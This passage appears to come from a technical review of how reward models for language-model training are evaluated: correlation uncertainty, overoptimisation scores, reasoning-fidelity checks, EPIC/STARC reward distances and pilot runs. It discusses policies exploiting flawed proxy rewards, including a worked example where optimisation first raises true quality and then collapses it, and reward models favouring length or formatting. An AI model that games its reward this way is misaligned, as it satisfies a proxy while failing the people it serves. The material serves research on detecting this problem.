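To find which of these measures best predicts the trained policy's performance, studies correlate each measure with that performance across several reward models. Most studies include only about ten reward models, because each one needs its own policy training run.

The standard way to find the uncertainty in a correlation r is Fisher's transformation,

z = ½ · ln( (1 + r) / (1 − r) )

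which is roughly normally distributed with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of reward models. For r = 0.6 and n = 10, z is 0.69 with a standard error of 0.38. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives an interval from −0.05 to 0.89.

| Number of reward models | 95% interval around a correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 6 | −0.41 to 0.95 |
| 10 | −0.05 to 0.89 |
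| 20 | 0.21 to 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.39 to 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.46 to 0.71 |

With ten reward models, a correlation of 0.6 is compatible with no relationship at all and with a very strong one.

Trying many measures makes this worse. If a study tests 16 independent and useless measures on ten reward models, the highest of the 16 correlations will typically be close to 0.6. The intervals in the table are also calculated as if the reward models were independent draws from a larger population, but reward models that share a pretrained model or a dataset provide less information than the same number of independent ones. A study with only one starting policy and one simulated ground truth provides no evidence about how much the correlation would change with others, however many reward models it uses. Labelling more test pairs would not solve any of these problems.

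### Scores designed to predict the trained policy

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, reduce a whole best-of-N curve to one number, the *degree of overoptimisation*. They fit Gao and colleagues' best-of-N formula to two curves, f for the ground truth and g for the reward model, and compute

γ = (area between f and g) / (area under f)

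The horizontal axis is the square root of the KL divergence and runs to about 2.4 with 1,024 samples per problem. As an example with invented constants, if f is d · (1 − 0.1d) and g is d · (0.8 − 0.2d), then γ is 0.43.

Despite its name, γ can be above zero even when performance never declines. A reward model that delivers half the possible gain at every N has a γ of 0.5, even if more optimisation always helps. γ is closer to the policy regret that Wen and colleagues measured, averaged over different amounts of optimisation.

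Kim and colleagues tested 14 public reward models with two policies on mathematics problems, where correctness can serve as the ground truth. γ predicted best-of-64 results well, but on the MATH500 problems this was nearly guaranteed, since best-of-64 is one point on the curve that defines γ. The PPO results are a better test, and γ explained over 70% of the variation in them (r² above 0.7), though with only ten reward models for one policy and nine for the other.

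Calculating γ takes over 500,000 scores per reward model, about nine hours at the speed Malik and colleagues report. Kim and colleagues therefore compared 16 tests that need less computation to see which came closest to γ. The table shows some results for one policy, with correctness as the ground truth.

| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | Scoring | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a human | One, from GPT-4 before RLHF | Single pair | 0.03 |
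| One from GPT-4o, in three styles | One from GPT-4o, in three styles | Average over nine pairs | 0.41 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a random model | Single pair | 0.82 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from random models | Must beat all nine | 0.94 |
| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | Average over nine pairs | 0.89 |
| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | Every correct one must beat every wrong one | 0.94 |

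The first row shows how RewardBench tests mathematics. Its correct solutions, written by humans, average 219 tokens, while GPT-4o's rewrites of them average 407. The wrong solutions are also longer than the human ones, so a reward model can tell correct from wrong by length. The second row follows RM-Bench. The best tests use several wrong solutions from different language models and keep the correct and wrong solutions similar in form.

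The all-or-nothing scoring predicted best-of-N results better than PPO results. Kim and colleagues suggest that a steady learning signal matters more for PPO than a perfect ranking. They also found that a test with an r² close to 0.9 for γ had an r² of only 0.74 for PPO results, while another test reached 0.83. They interpret this as Goodhart's law. But the two PPO values correspond to correlations of 0.86 and 0.91 across at most ten reward models, so the difference may well be noise.

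*R-Align* proposes checking a generative reward model's reasons as well as its verdict. In its example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but only because that answer has a bulleted list. Gemini-3-Pro writes a reference explanation for each pair of answers in three benchmarks and judges whether the reward model's reasons match it. The *fidelity score* is the share of pairs with both the right verdict and matching reasons. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, the two equally accurate reward models whose policies diverged, score 30.6% and 44.5% on HelpSteer3.

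Across the reward models in *R-Align*, label accuracy had a Pearson correlation of 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained policy's average performance, while the fidelity score had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. This contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B, whose policy collapsed although its accuracy was typical of the group. The pattern is different among the other six reward models, which are the ones listed in the published table of policy results.

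| Benchmark | Accuracy, all | Fidelity, all | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Fidelity still does better on all three benchmarks, but six reward models are too few to establish a difference of this size. The collapse is important evidence in itself, because the fidelity score signalled a problem and accuracy did not, but it is only one case. There is also a smaller counterexample. Training Qwen3-14B on preference labels alone lowered its fidelity score on all three benchmarks, yet the policy trained with it scored slightly higher than before, at 59.4 against 59.1.

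The fidelity score also depends on Gemini-3-Pro, which writes the reference explanations and judges whether the reward model's explanations match them. A reward model that reasons soundly but differently from Gemini could lose points. *R-Align* found high agreement between the judge and people (an F1 score of 0.90), but checked only 53 cases, all from one reward model. The score can't be used on a conventional reward model, which produces no explanations.

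*Personalized RewardBench* checks its predictions with best-of-16 and PPO, using six conventional reward models and a half-billion-parameter policy. A larger language model judged the answers against each user's criteria, and the starting policy averaged 0.136.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
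| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

*Personalized RewardBench* describes the link between its accuracy scores and these results as strong, but the Spearman correlations are only 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. With six reward models, the confidence interval around 0.37 runs from about −0.6 to 0.9. The benchmark identified the best reward model, and two older benchmarks had lower correlations. But it ranked InternLM2-1.8B last, although that model came second under both methods. The paper gives narrow confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy and concludes that the rankings are robust. Those intervals reflect the number of test questions, so they are not evidence that another six reward models would show the same pattern.

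The best-of-16 results in the same table predict the PPO results much better. The two rankings differ only in the order of two neighbours, a Spearman correlation of 0.94, which supports including best-of-N curves in the test. However, best-of-16 improved on the starting policy with all six reward models, whereas PPO made it worse with two of them. These PPO runs had no KL penalty, which probably made the failures more severe.

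### Distances between reward functions

Another approach compares the reward model directly with the ground-truth reward, without optimising a policy. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known measure of this kind, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison).

EPIC begins by deciding which differences to ignore. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best. Neither does *potential shaping*, which adds

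(discount factor) · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward for each step, where Φ gives every state a value and the discount factor reduces the weight of later rewards. A system gains Φ when it enters a state and gives it back when it leaves, so over a whole run only the starting state matters. For a reward model that scores complete outputs, the starting state is the prompt, and shaping amounts to the constant per prompt that Bradley-Terry training leaves free.

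EPIC converts both reward functions to a standard form without shaping and calculates the Pearson correlation ρ between them over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is

D = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

The EPIC distance between two reward functions is 0 if they are equivalent and 1 if they are exactly opposite. When a reward model scores complete outputs, a team can make a similar comparison by subtracting each prompt's average score from the scores of its outputs, then correlating the results with the ratings.

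Unlike ranking accuracy, EPIC distance depends on the spacing between scores. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 rank three outputs in the same order as scores of 1, 2 and 100, but the Pearson correlation between the two sets is 0.87 and the EPIC distance is 0.25.

Gleave and colleagues prove that the ground-truth reward lost by following the best policy for the proxy is at most

16 · K · (size of the true reward) · D / (1 − discount factor)

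K is the largest density ratio between what the two best policies do and the data used to calculate D, so coverage matters here too. Without a KL penalty, the best policy may always write an output that the starting policy writes once in a million samples, which makes K a million. Even with perfect coverage, no later steps to discount, and a correlation of 0.99, the bound allows a loss of 1.1 times the size of the true reward. The bound shows that the loss vanishes as D approaches zero, but it is too loose to use for approving a particular reward model.

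*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that converting to the standard form can require rewards for transitions unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where its scores are unreliable. Subtracting averages over sampled outputs avoids this problem.

*STARC* (2023) generalises EPIC to a family of distances that differ in how they remove shaping, normalise the scale and measure the remaining difference. Gleave and colleagues note that no distance can guarantee a minimum loss in every environment, since actions make no difference in some environments. STARC distances take the environment into account and give both upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss. A large distance therefore means that the proxy ranks some pair of policies wrongly and that the error causes a substantial loss.

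Both measures compute a proxy's distance from the ground-truth reward, so they need that reward or something close to it. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a benchmark's creators could pay once for a trusted substitute. If the substitute is within ε of the truth, a candidate's distance from the truth is at most its distance from the substitute plus ε. Without any ground truth, they suggest grouping reward models by their distances from one another and trusting large groups more, because several methods have produced similar results. This is risky when the reward models were trained on similar preference data, because they can share biases, as Eisenstein and colleagues found with ensembles.

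Wolf and colleagues standardise proxy and ground-truth scores and then compare their distributions, because average rewards can hide differences among the highest-scoring outputs. This detects a proxy that gives too many top scores. But two reward models can have identical score distributions and give their top scores to different outputs, so this method can't replace comparing the scores for each output.

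### When a pilot run is worth its cost

A short training run, or pilot, can test things that a fixed set of outputs can't, including whether PPO's critic can handle the scores and whether the policy quickly learns to exploit a flaw that it rarely hit at the start. Suppose a full run takes 100 units of compute and a pilot takes 5, so piloting two candidates takes 10. If piloting would expose half of the bad choices, it saves compute on average once the chance of wasting the full run exceeds 20%. Pilots are therefore most useful when the measures that need less compute disagree, as they do for A and B, or when the reward model comes from a different lineage from the policy. For a small policy that trains in a few hours, the full run can serve as the pilot.

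The proxy reward can keep rising while the policy collapses, as happened with RRM-32B, so the team should have annotators or a trusted judge compare outputs from several checkpoints with the starting policy's.

Gleave and colleagues describe two ways that testing a reward model by training a policy on it can mislead. The algorithm may fail to optimise a good reward model, for instance because of a poor learning rate, which makes the reward model look bad. A bad reward model can also look good if its errors didn't matter in the situations tested. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the reward model ranks A first, C second and B third. The policy correctly chooses A, and the error appears only when A is unavailable. Similarly, a pilot on 1,000 prompts may not include the kind of question on which the reward model fails.

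Pilot runs are also short, so they can miss overoptimisation, which comes late in training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small example that can be calculated exactly.

| Output | Starting probability | Ground truth | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

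The proxy overrates only d and e, which the policy rarely writes. When two sampled outputs differ, the proxy orders them correctly 94% of the time. The ground-truth reward starts at 0.31 and rises to 0.68 with best-of-8. With best-of-16 it is still 0.63, about twice the starting value, so a test that stopped there would look like a success. It then falls to 0.35 with 64 samples and 0.18 with 256. Optimising the policy's probabilities directly under a KL penalty gives a similar rise and fall, with a peak of about 0.67 and a drop to 0.40 when the penalty is weak (β = 0.05). A more restricted optimiser, which can shift the policy only along one fixed feature and by a limited amount, ends at 0.60, so how well the proxy guides training depends on the optimisation method.

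A team can run a pilot with a weaker KL penalty or a higher learning rate than planned, until the policy has moved further from its starting point than the team intends to go. If the judged quality holds up, the planned run has some margin for error. These more aggressive settings can also cause failures that the planned ones would avoid, so a collapse calls for a second pilot at the planned settings before the team rejects the reward model.
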